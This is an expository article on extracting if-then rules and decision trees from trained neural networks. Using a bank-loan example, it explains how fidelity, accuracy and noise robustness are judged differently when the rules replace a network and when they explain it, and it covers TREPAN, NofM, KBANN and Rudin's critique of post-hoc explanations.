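# Rules Extracted from Neural Networks: Generalisation and Noise Robustness in Replacement and in Explanation

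## What rule extraction is and how extracted rules are judged

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into a description that people can read, usually a set of if-then rules, and that gives nearly the same answers as the network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and dated the first method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined, but it has returned in recent years along with wider concern about the opacity of neural networks. The trained network is called the source network, and the description extracted from it is called a rule model. A rule model may be a list of rules, a decision tree or an automaton (a device that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads a sequence).

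A rule model extracted from a neural network can replace the network or explain it. For example, a bank might have records of 10,000 past loans, each listing the borrower's income, debts, years in the current job and whether the borrower repaid. It trains a network on these records to predict repayment, then extracts a decision tree from the network. In replacement use, the bank retires the network and uses the tree to decide on every new application. In explanatory use, the network goes on deciding, and the tree only shows loan officers and auditors how it does so. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) draws a similar distinction for learning algorithms in general. In that account, people apply them for performance, to get a task done, or for discovery, to understand the data, and often for both.

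### Networks, rules and trees

Most extraction methods assume a feedforward network, with units arranged in layers. The input layer holds the applicant's figures. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every incoming value by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function, such as one that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The last layer gives the answer, here "approve" or "refuse".

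Training sets the network's weights, usually by backpropagation with gradient descent. This algorithm compares the network's output with the recorded outcome, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. After many passes through the data, the network may predict well, but what it has learned is spread across all the weights, so a loan officer cannot learn anything from a single weight.

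A classification rule is much easier to read than the neural network it is extracted from. It has a condition and a class, as in "if debt exceeds 40% of income, then refuse". Some methods produce M-of-N rules, which apply when at least M of N listed conditions hold ("refuse if at least two of these three are true"). Others produce oblique rules, whose conditions are inequalities on weighted sums of several inputs, or fuzzy rules, which use graded terms such as "high debt".

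A decision tree arranges conditions in an order. Each internal node holds a test, each branch an outcome of the test, and each leaf a class. Suppose the bank's tree first tests whether debt exceeds 40% of income, and refuses if it does. Otherwise it tests whether the applicant has been in the job for less than a year, and approves if not. For the remaining applicants it tests whether income is below 20,000. Every path from the top of the tree to a leaf is one rule, so this tree amounts to four:

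- If debt exceeds 40% of income, refuse.
- If debt is 40% or less and the applicant has a year or more in the job, approve.
- If debt is 40% or less, the applicant has less than a year in the job and income is below 20,000, refuse.
- If debt is 40% or less, the applicant has less than a year in the job and income is 20,000 or more, approve.

Exactly one of these rules applies to each applicant. In a free-standing set of rules, more than one rule may apply to an applicant, or none may.

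### Two routes from network to rules

The decompositional approach derives rules for each hidden and output unit from the weights, then chains them together until they run from inputs to answers. According to *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, almost all methods of this sort assume that training has not much changed what each unit stands for, and that each unit in the trained network is always either nearly on (close to 1) or nearly off (close to 0). A unit that is either on or off behaves like a yes-or-no rule, so the method then has to find which combinations of inputs switch it on.

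Suppose one hidden unit in the bank's network switches on when its weighted sum exceeds 4. It has four yes-or-no inputs: high debt (weight 5), short time in job (3), low income (2) and home ownership (−2). High debt alone gives a sum of 5, which switches the unit on unless the applicant owns a home. High debt with a short time in the job gives 8, and high debt with low income gives 7, so both combinations switch it on even for homeowners. A short time in the job with low income gives 5, which is enough only for applicants who don't own a home. These four combinations are the unit's rules. Towell and Shavlik's Subset algorithm finds such rules by collecting sets of positive weights whose sum exceeds the threshold, then adding whichever negative inputs must be absent.

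Each additional incoming link doubles the number of subsets of a unit's links, so a unit with 20 links has over a million. Andrews, Tickle and Diederich noted in a review chapter that Subset and the earlier KT algorithm both take exponential time for this reason. Fu, who devised KT, limited the number of conditions per rule. This makes the search feasible, but it can miss important rules.

The pedagogical route ignores the weights. It treats the source network as a black box, collects its answers on many inputs, and trains a readable model on those answers. The best-known example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced. It begins by relabelling: the network's answer replaces the recorded label of every training case. It then grows a tree from a single leaf. At each step it picks the leaf *n* with the highest value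 of

reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)),

where reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity the estimated share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A leaf that receives 10% of cases and agrees on half of them scores 0.05, so it comes before a leaf that receives 40% and agrees on nine in ten, which scores 0.04.

To choose the test for that leaf, TREPAN supplements the training cases with new ones that it generates to satisfy all the tests on the way to the leaf, and that the network labels. Ordinary tree learners run short of data as they go deeper, because each split divides the cases again. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases for every split. It stops splitting a leaf once nearly all cases there fall in one class, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in those experiments.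 One weakness is that TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, based on how often that value occurs in the training data, so some of its invented applicants combine figures that no real applicant would have.

The pedagogical route needs only the network's answers, so it works on a network of any shape. Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, listed six pedagogical algorithms, six decompositional ones and two hybrids (called eclectic in the literature), and found only one, DeepRED, designed for networks with many hidden layers. However, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, judged that decompositional methods generally describe how inputs relate to outputs more accurately, and that pedagogical rules may fail to carry over to test data.

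### Accuracy, fidelity and the other measures

A model can fit the cases it learned from and still fail on others. If the bank grew a tree with a separate leaf for each of its 10,000 borrowers, the tree would be right about all of them but of little use for the next applicant. This is called overfitting, and it happens when a model learns accidents of its training data along with the pattern. To detect it, researchers keep some cases out of training as test data and measure the finished model's accuracy on them. This accuracy is called generalisation, and Craven treated "predictive accuracy" and "generalization" as synonyms.

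For *n* test cases, let *yᵢ* be the correct answer to case *xᵢ*, *N*(*xᵢ*) the source network's answer and *R*(*xᵢ*) the rule model's. Then

accuracy of *R* = (number of cases where *R*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*) / *n*

fidelity of *R* to *N* = (number of cases where *R*(*xᵢ*) = *N*(*xᵢ*)) / *n*

The second formula does not include the correct answer. Suppose the bank tests the network and the tree on 1,000 loans. Both are right on 860 and both are wrong on 80. Only the network is right on 40, and only the tree is right on 20. The tree's accuracy is then 88% and its fidelity is 94%. The 80 shared mistakes raise its fidelity, and the 20 loans that only the tree gets right lower it.

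Two models' accuracy scores only set limits on how often the models agree. With two possible answers, fidelity can lie anywhere from the sum of the two accuracies minus 1 up to 1 minus the difference between them. For the bank, with accuracies of 90% and 88%, the range is 78% to 98%. This matters when reading older papers, because Andrews, Tickle and Diederich described fidelity as agreement between the "generalization performance" of network and rules, which could be read as a comparison of scores. Craven and Shavlik counted agreement case by case, and their results show how much the two measures can differ. C4.5 in the table is a standard tree learner that they trained on the recorded labels, without a network.

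| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a DNA task) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The heart-disease tree is the least accurate of the four extracted trees but the second most faithful. On promoters, the tree was right more often than it agreed with its network. Since that task has two classes, the figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on roughly 6% of test cases, and that the reverse was true on roughly 9%.

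Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand the rule model. Researchers mostly measure it by size, counting the rules and the conditions in each, though Craven and Shavlik conceded that comprehensibility is hard to measure and that size is a stand-in. Which model looks simpler can depend on what is counted. On heart disease, TREPAN's trees had fewer internal nodes than C4.5's (11.8 against 17.5 on average) but more symbols (20.8 against 17.5), because an M-of-N test puts several conditions into one node. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) added that symbolic form alone does not make a model understandable, since understanding also depends on the type of logical expression and on how conditions are grouped and named.

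Consistency has two definitions. Andrews, Tickle and Diederich call an algorithm consistent if it produces the same rules each time it runs on the same trained network, a property also known as extraction stability. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call it consistent if the rules' predictions stay the same when the network is trained in separate sessions. An algorithm could easily meet only the first definition, because separate training sessions can produce different networks.

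### The two lists of criteria

The most widely used scheme, from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), describes an extraction method along five dimensions: the form of the rules, how far the method looks inside the network, whether the network needs special training, the quality of the rules, and the computing effort. The three researchers divided rule quality into four parts, adapted from Towell and Shavlik: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. They did not expect any method to do well on everything at once. In their later chapter, they suggested that a patient-monitoring system should put accuracy and fidelity first, even if this makes the rules somewhat less comprehensible.

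Taha and Ghosh (1999) presented three extraction techniques in *Symbolic interpretation of artificial neural networks* and tried them on data about iris flowers and breast cancer. Nguyen and colleagues credit Taha and Ghosh with a list of eleven criteria, some for judging the rules and some for judging the algorithm that extracts them.

| Criterion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | How much information the explanation presents |
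| Comprehensiveness | Fidelity of the rules to what the network has learned |
| Comprehensibility | Whether the rules make the model's workings understandable |
| Transparency | How easily people can inspect the rules to account for a decision |
| Generalisation | Performance of the rules on new cases |
| Mobility | Whether the algorithm works on different network architectures |
| Adaptability | Whether the rules can change when the network has further training |
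| Theory refinement | Ability to cope with missing data or faulty expert knowledge |
| Robustness | Insensitivity of the rules to noise in the training data |
| Computational complexity | Computing resources needed to extract and apply the rules |
| Scalability | How the algorithm copes with larger networks and harder problems |

The 1995 scheme divides rule quality into four parts. One of them, accuracy, is close to generalisation, but none is close to robustness to noise.

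### Four meanings of robustness

Taha and Ghosh use "robustness" to mean noise robustness, or how well the extracted rules hold up when the training data contain errors, such as when a clerk records a repaid loan as a default or leaves a digit out of an income. An experimenter can measure it by flipping, say, a tenth of the training labels, repeating both training and extraction, and testing the new rules on clean cases. Relabelling cases with the network's answers can preserve errors, because a network that has learned a clerk's mistake repeats it in its labels. Andrews, Tickle and Diederich described relabelled cases as free of noise and of conflicts, which is true in the sense that the network gives identical applicants identical answers.

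Robustness to small input changes concerns a single decision by a trained model. Even if the bank's tree was trained on clean records, it may approve a newly hired applicant with an income of 20,100 and refuse one with 19,900, because a tree's output changes abruptly at each threshold.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train or test a model and those it receives later. If the bank starts lending to students, or a recession changes who applies, the tree may lose accuracy. It may also lose fidelity, because its agreement with the network was measured on the old kind of applicant, and the two models can give quite different predictions for the new kind.

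Extraction stability, finally, concerns the algorithm, not the data or the applicants. TREPAN generates its invented cases at random, so two runs on the same network can produce different trees, possibly with the same fidelity. LIME, which explains one prediction at a time by sampling nearby inputs, has the same problem, and Nguyen and colleagues list several later variants designed to make its explanations more stable.

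### What studies report now

There is still no common standard for judging extracted rules. Stan and colleagues examined 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that combine deep networks with rules, logic or other symbolic structures; 79 of them extract such structures from a trained network. The extraction studies emphasise modelling the whole network's behaviour and checking faithfulness, a near-synonym of fidelity. Across all 273, however, evaluation practices varied widely, and few studies tested explanations on people. The reviewers recommended reporting faithfulness alongside accuracy and, where the stakes are high, including user studies or protocols designed for auditors. El Mekkaoui and colleagues, whose review covers only extraction, define five measures of rule quality: the four from 1995 and completeness, which is the share of cases that the rules cover. None of these assesses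 sensitivity to noise in the training data.

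## Why the intended use decides which criteria count

Under the 1995 scheme, a good rule model has both accuracy and fidelity, whatever its intended use. Zhou (2004) argued in *Rule Extraction* that this confuses two goals, and that on some cases no rule model can serve both.

### Zhou's two goals

The argument started from a pedagogical algorithm that Zhou and two colleagues had published a year earlier. The algorithm had two settings. One produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and the other produced rules with high accuracy and moderate fidelity. The four criteria from 1995 did not determine which setting to prefer.

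The conflict does not depend on that algorithm. When the network gets a test case wrong, changing the rules to copy its answer on that case lowers their accuracy, while changing them to give the correct answer lowers their fidelity. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Several groups had reported rules that generalised better than the network they came from, and Zhou pointed out that raising such rules to 100% fidelity must bring their accuracy down to the network's.

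The dilemma arises only where the network is wrong, because everywhere else the correct answer is also the faithful one. If a network is right 95% of the time, the two measures can conflict on at most 5% of cases. Zhou suspected that the size of the conflict depends on the number of training examples and on the complexity of the task and the network, but left this for later work.

Zhou resolved the dilemma by asking what the rules are for. People accept a network's opacity because it is more accurate than other methods on some tasks. If another method is more accurate, they should use that one. So they want an accurate model that they can read, and the network is a tool for producing it. Zhou called this rule extraction *using* neural networks, which corresponds to replacement use. The goal does not include copying the network, so Zhou dropped fidelity and kept accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility.

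Zhou also recognised a secondary goal, understanding how a trained network works. This is rule extraction *for* neural networks, or explanatory use. For this goal, Zhou dropped accuracy as a criterion and kept fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. As long as the rules reproduce the network, "we do not care whether they generalize well or not". Rules more accurate than the network are even undesirable here, because they can't show how the network works.

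Later writers kept the division but did not always agree on which goal was the main one. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, put explanation first and treated better accuracy as the alternative purpose. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) extends the argument to black boxes in general, and calls accuracy "an irrelevant and misleading metric" if the black box is to stay in use. Even so, according to *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), related work on extracting rules from ensembles of decision trees compares methods on predictive performance and neglects fidelity.

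Nguyen and colleagues made a similar division, but they started from Taha and Ghosh's longer list, which includes noise robustness, a criterion Zhou had not discussed. They reasoned that generalisation and robustness matter for a network because its purpose is to learn a task. For algorithms that generate alternative models to networks, they concluded that "the use of generalization and robustness are thus important to evaluate them". Their own rules were meant to interpret trained networks, so they chose fidelity, to ensure "a faithful (correct) representation of the original model". They assessed their algorithms, one of which converts a network exactly into a tree, on fidelity, size and transparency. Their position is milder than Zhou's because they only prioritised certain criteria for interpretation, whereas Zhou excluded accuracy.

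### When rules outperform their network

For a task with two classes, a short calculation shows how fidelity and accuracy are related. Let e_N be the network's error rate, e_R the rules' error rate, and d the share of cases on which they disagree, so that fidelity is 1 − d. Let q be the share of all cases on which the network is wrong and the rules disagree with it. With only two possible answers, the rules are right on all of those cases. They are wrong in the following situations:

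- The network is wrong and the rules agree with it, which happens on a share e_N − q of cases.
- The network is right and the rules disagree with it, which happens on a share d − q.

Adding the two shares gives

e_R = e_N + d − 2q.

The rules therefore make fewer errors than the network only if q is greater than d/2, meaning that more than half of the disagreements are on cases the network gets wrong. Suppose the bank tests its network on 1,000 loans. The network is wrong on 100, and the rules disagree with it on 80.

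| Disagreements where the network is wrong | Disagreements where the network is right | Errors made by the rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 60 | 92% |
| 40 | 40 | 100 | 92% |
| 10 | 70 | 160 | 92% |

Rules with a fidelity of 92% can thus be much more accurate than the network or much less accurate. If the 80 disagreements were scattered at random, only about 8 would fall on the network's errors, and the rules would be wrong on about 164 loans. To outperform the network, the rules must disagree with it mainly where it is wrong. This can happen when the network has overfitted, because a small tree cannot reproduce all of the network's irregular details and may lose mostly the harmful ones. Only a test of accuracy can show whether this has happened in a given case.

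In *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, Vilone and Longo (2021) applied five extraction methods to networks trained on 15 public datasets. One task was to tell from recordings of brain activity whether a person's eyes were open, and the network was only about 55% accurate. C4.5Rule-PANE, which trains a standard rule learner on cases labelled by the network, produced 2,768 rules with 81.9% fidelity and 52.7% accuracy. TREPAN produced two rules with 68.6% fidelity and 60.1% accuracy. If the network was about equally accurate on the cases used to score the rules, the formula implies that the network was wrong in roughly 58% of the cases where TREPAN's rules disagreed with it, against 44% for C4.5Rule-PANE. By Zhou's reasoning, TREPAN's rules are the better replacement and C4.5Rule-PANE's the better explanation, although few people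 would want to deploy either set because the network had barely learned the task.

When the rules never disagree with the network (d = 0), they have exactly the network's accuracy. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that achieves this by decomposing the whole network into a rule list. A shorter selection from that list is easier to understand but slightly less accurate than the network. In a two-class task, this lower accuracy means that fewer than half of the shorter list's disagreements with the network were on inputs the network had misclassified.

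The formula also suggests that Zhou went too far in calling fidelity irrelevant to replacement. The rules' error rate cannot exceed e_N + d, so rules with 99% fidelity to a network that is wrong on 10% of cases are wrong on at most 11%. The bank can also check fidelity on thousands of applications whose outcomes are not yet known, but must wait years to measure accuracy on them. Fidelity is therefore useful evidence for a replacement when labelled test cases are scarce, provided the network is accurate on cases of that kind.

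With more than two classes, the rules can disagree with a wrong network and still be wrong. Let c be the share of cases on which the network is wrong and the rules are right. The formula becomes

e_R = e_N + d − q − c,

and the rules outperform the network only if the errors they correct outnumber the correct answers they spoil. It is still necessary that more than half of the disagreements fall on network errors, but it is no longer enough. Suppose again that 60 of the 80 disagreements do, but that the rules are right on only 15 of those 60 and replace one wrong answer with another on the remaining 45. They are then wrong on 105 cases, five more than the network, and their fidelity is still 92%.

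### Errors in the training labels

The same reasoning applies to noise. Suppose a clerk at one branch of the bank recorded many repaid loans as defaults, and the network learned from these records to refuse applicants from that branch. An auditor who wants to know how the network decides needs to see the rule "if the application comes from this branch, then refuse". An extraction method that removed this rule would hide the fault the auditor is looking for. If the bank plans to replace the network with the extracted rules, however, the rule is a defect, because the new system would keep refusing sound applicants. Vilone and Longo make the related point that a conflict between extracted rules and expert knowledge can be a sign that something is wrong with the model.

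Suppose that a network makes 100 errors on 1,000 cases, and that 40 of them come from wrong labels that it memorised. A rule model gives the correct answer on those 40 cases and copies the network on all the others, so it makes 60 errors and its fidelity is 96%. It is clearly better as a replacement, but it fails as an explanation on the 40 cases that would have exposed the faulty records, and a reader could not tell this from its high fidelity.

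Noise robustness therefore needs a different test for each use. In both cases, the experimenter flips some training labels, retrains the network and extracts the rules again. The experimenter should then measure the rules' accuracy on clean cases if they are meant to replace the network, but their fidelity to the retrained network, including its new faults, if they are meant to explain it. Explanatory rules may change a great deal between the clean and noisy runs and still be good, if the network changed as much.

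An explanation can show only so much noise. A systematic mistake, such as the one at the branch, fits into a single rule. But if the network has memorised several hundred unrelated mistakes, each affecting only applicants very similar to one past borrower, a list of them all would be too long to read. Explanatory rules should also be free of errors introduced during extraction. A method that learned partly from the recorded labels could pick up mistakes that the network had ignored and present them as the network's reasons. Relabelling prevents this, because a clerk's mistake can then reach the rules only through the network.

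### Fidelity on new cases

Zhou's remark that explanatory rules need not generalise is true only of accuracy. Their fidelity, meaning their agreement with the network, must still hold on cases not used to extract them, because rules can overfit the network's answers just as they can overfit recorded outcomes. Zhou's own formula does measure fidelity on test cases.

This can be hard to achieve. Ramon and colleagues studied models that predict from very many sparse inputs, such as the Facebook pages a person has liked. In one dataset they cite, users liked on average 170 of 55,814 pages, so a rule about a single page applies to very few people. Rule learners are also prone to overfitting when there are so many inputs. Ramon and colleagues grouped the inputs into broader categories and found that, across nine datasets, rules about these categories generally mimicked the original models better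 than rules about individual inputs.

Good fidelity on held-out cases may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Simplified copies of transformers, the networks behind language models, have lost fidelity on new kinds of input. Even among familiar cases, fidelity can be high on average but low for some groups. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, proposed grading faithfulness separately for different parts of the input space, so that people can rely on an explanation where it holds. The bank could measure fidelity separately for each leaf of its tree. The tree might have 98% fidelity for applicants with a long-held job and only 80% for recent hires, and a loan officer explaining a refusal to a recent hire ought to know that.

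### Stability and what robustness scores measure

Extraction stability matters more for an explanation than for a replacement. Suppose two runs of TREPAN on the bank's network give trees that are each 92% faithful. The trees may disagree with each other on up to 16% of applicants, and one may rely mainly on debt while the other relies on time in the job. If both are accurate, the bank can pick either and apply it to everyone. An auditor trying to find out how the network decides can't pick either one, because the answer depends on which tree is chosen. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) discusses this as the Rashomon problem, in which even faithful explanations can be arbitrary.

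Zhou kept consistency as a criterion for both uses, but required only that predictions stay the same across training sessions. Ramon and colleagues set a stricter test, in which slightly different sessions should yield the same explanation. The two trees just described would probably fail both tests, but two differently worded rule sets could pass Zhou's and fail Ramon's.

Vilone and Longo measured robustness by adding random noise to the inputs and checking whether the rules' answers stayed the same when the changes were too small to alter the network's answer. This measure does not cover repeated extraction or errors in training labels. Taken alone, it can also give useless rules a high score, because rules that give no answer have no answer to change. On a bank-marketing task, an extraction method called REFNE produced rules that covered about 1% of cases and had 1% fidelity, yet scored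 a perfect 1.0 for robustness. On a chess task, it produced no rules and also scored 1.0.

Fidelity also conflicted with brevity in the same study. C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on all 15 datasets, but its rule sets ranged from 397 rules to more than 150,000. On census income data, it needed 1,152 rules for 97.9% fidelity, while TREPAN reached 90.0% with nine. Vilone and Longo scored each method on eight measures and found too little evidence to call any method superior overall. The eight measures included accuracy, although the study was about explanation, so Zhou's advice to leave accuracy out has not become standard.

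### Faithful, convincing and true

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They warn against treating one as evidence of the other. A judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who sees no explanation, because the false account carries legal weight.

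Their advice on evaluation also supports Zhou. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not use correct answers supplied by people, since an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes. They also argue that such tests should not rely on how well people perform with the explanation's help. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

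Readers may also mistake a faithful explanation of a model for a fact about the world. If the bank's tree refuses low earners who are new in their jobs, a loan officer may conclude that changing jobs causes default. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even with a perfectly accurate model and a perfectly faithful explanation. The model's predictions can match the outcomes, and the explanation can match the model, even if the model doesn't reach its predictions in the way the outcomes come about. Such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but the hypothesis needs support from elsewhere, such as established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

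What Craven called discovery complicates the division into two uses. A biologist who extracts rules to learn about genes is neither replacing the network nor auditing it. Both accuracy and fidelity matter to the biologist, because rules that faithfully describe an inaccurate network are a poor guide to genes. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, holds that every explanation has a ground truth, which is the causal model of the relevant system. That system is the cell for the biologist and the network for an auditor, so Karimi's view is compatible with putting fidelity first in an audit.

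### Rudin's objection

More radically, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people making high-stakes decisions should give up explaining black boxes altogether and use models they can interpret from the start. On this view, explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make that model redundant. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and if users can't tell which cases those are, they can't trust either the explanation or the model.

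The first step of this argument is incomplete. Methods such as *NN2Rules* do produce rules that always agree with the network, and the full list could replace it. But an exact list may be too long for anyone to follow, so people may still want a shorter, approximate account of how the network behaves. The worry about the remaining 10% is harder to dismiss, and reporting fidelity region by region only reduces it.

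Rudin also points out that a model can have high fidelity to another, giving nearly the same answers, while relying on different variables. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin explained that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not.

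*Re-interpreting rules interpretability* (Adilova, Kamp and colleagues, 2023) raises the same problem for rules that mimic a black box, since such rules show another way of reaching the same predictions. Using fidelity to test faithfulness therefore relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The COMPAS example shows how this assumption can fail. High fidelity is thus only partial evidence for an explanation, although low fidelity is good evidence against it.

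*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that a separate mechanism produces such explanations, with no formal connection to the original model. This fairly describes the pedagogical route. Decompositional rules come from the network's own weights, so they are more likely to show how it computes its answers, as long as the method's assumptions about the units hold. To check the reasons behind a rule model's answers, researchers can also compare which inputs matter most to it and to the original model. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* describes this as a test of internal fidelity, which is hard to assess. The task is easier when the original is a large set of rules. Adilova and colleagues summarise such sets with broader rules, and score each broad rule by the proportion of the original rules it covers that make the same prediction.

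Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved performance significantly. For predicting rearrest, three rules based on age and number of past crimes were as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information per person. If clerks mistype 1% of items, over half of all COMPAS forms contain an error. Such errors are noise in the inputs at the time of decision, not in the training data, and short rules are less exposed to them because they use fewer inputs.

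None of this counts against using extracted rules in place of the network. If the rules are accurate and short enough to read, they are the kind of model Rudin recommends. Rudin also accepts using black boxes in the search for a good model, for example to find out how accurate a model can be.

### Replies and the recent debate

Some critics question whether interpretable models are as clear as Rudin assumed. *No silver bullet* points out that the term "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim of inherent interpretability needs checking like any other. Researchers considered attention mechanisms, which weight parts of a text differently, inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that an approximation must deviate from the model somewhere, but conclude that the field should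 work out when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* disputes the claim about accuracy, saying that intrinsically explainable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Whether this view or Rudin's is right depends on the task, and the bank could find out by testing. If a readable model matches the network's accuracy on new loans, the bank has little reason to keep the network and explain it. If the readable model is clearly less accurate, the bank has to weigh the extra errors against the risk of misleading explanations.

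Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but defend them on the grounds that people also rely on human experts' explanations, which often fail to match how the experts reached their judgments. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system highlighted relevant areas of the image. This result shows that an explanation can be useful, but it can't show that the explanation was faithful, a distinction Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate with their imaginary highlighter. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, which is closer to a test of understanding. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which explanations increased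 people's uncritical reliance on a system or made joint performance worse.

Later formal results support Rudin's side of the debate. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked what someone learns from an explanation of a single prediction. They start with all the functions the model might be, keep those that give the observed prediction, and then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step reduces the complexity of the set, meaning roughly how well its functions can fit random labels.

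By this standard, several popular methods reveal nothing useful about complex models. Anchors, which are if-then rules for single predictions, are informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. To fix this, Günther and colleagues suggest that the developer could disclose that the model is simple or that its output changes smoothly, or could confirm that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case.

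Their proofs do not cover rule models of a whole network. Each rule in such a model already applies to a region, and the bank can measure its fidelity there on new applicants. This partly provides the second remedy, but testing a sample cannot guarantee that the network treats everyone else in the region the same way.

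## Rules learned through networks from small and noisy medical and genetic data

A rule model meant to replace a network should be nearly as accurate as the network. It should also be more accurate than a readable model learned directly from the same data, since otherwise training the network was unnecessary. Early experiments tested both requirements on DNA sequences and medical records, mostly in data sets of only a few hundred cases.

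Extracting rules from a trained network is no easier computationally than learning them directly from data. Zhou cites a proof that both problems are NP-hard in many cases, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. The argument for using a network is that, where it is more accurate than a tree learner, the extracted rules may keep part of that advantage.

### Expert rules built into a network

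In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), Towell and Shavlik worked on two tasks from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. The other was to find splice junctions, the borders between the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out.

Work on both tasks started from expert rules. Each promoter example was a strand of DNA 57 bases long, written in A, C, G and T. The expert rules classify a strand as a promoter if it has the right contact region and the right conformation. The contact region needs two short sequences, the minus-35 site and the minus-10 site. One rule for the minus-35 site requires CTTGAC starting at position −37, and three other rules give alternatives. The promoter rules classified only 50% of their examples correctly, and the splice-junction rules classified 61% correctly.

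The KBANN algorithm turns such rules into a network. Each conclusion, such as "minus-35 site present", becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a link with a large weight. KBANN also adds links with small weights that correspond to no rule, so that the network can learn conditions the experts left out. It sets the weights and biases so that, before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights on classified examples.

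This head start helps when examples are few, because the network doesn't have to learn from scratch which bases are important or what its hidden units should represent. It also makes rules easier to extract. Towell and Shavlik found that the units in their trained networks had kept their original meanings and were nearly always either on or off. The rules extracted from a unit that began as "minus-35 site present" could therefore use that name.

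### Extracting "M of N" rules

Subset, the algorithm that looks for every combination of links able to switch a unit on, tends to produce long and repetitive lists. Towell and Shavlik noticed that these lists often contained a single M-of-N condition written out in full. "At least 5 of these 10", for example, takes 252 ordinary rules. Their own algorithm, NofM, searches for M-of-N conditions directly:

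1. For each hidden and output unit, it puts links with similar weights into groups.
2. It replaces every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. It removes groups that never affect whether the unit is on or off.
4. It holds the weights fixed and retrains the biases.
5. It writes each unit as a rule with a threshold and weighted conditions.
6. Where it can, it simplifies the rule until the weights and the threshold disappear.

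Towell and Shavlik illustrated this with a unit that has seven yes-or-no inputs and switches on when its weighted sum exceeds 10.9. Three of the weights are close to 6 and four are close to 1. Averaging each group gives weights of 6.1 and 1.1. One heavy input together with all four light ones gives 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is too little, while two heavy inputs alone give 12.2, which is enough. The light inputs therefore never affect the result, so NofM drops them and leaves the rule "if at least two of these three inputs are true, then the unit is on".

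Real units are seldom this simple. To decide which groups to remove, NofM usually goes through the training examples and drops groups that aren't needed to classify any of them correctly. Step 4 also involves new learning, because it retrains the biases. NofM's rules therefore come partly from the network and partly from a new fit to the data. The new fit does no harm, and may help, if the rules are meant to replace the network, but it would be a flaw if they were meant to explain it.

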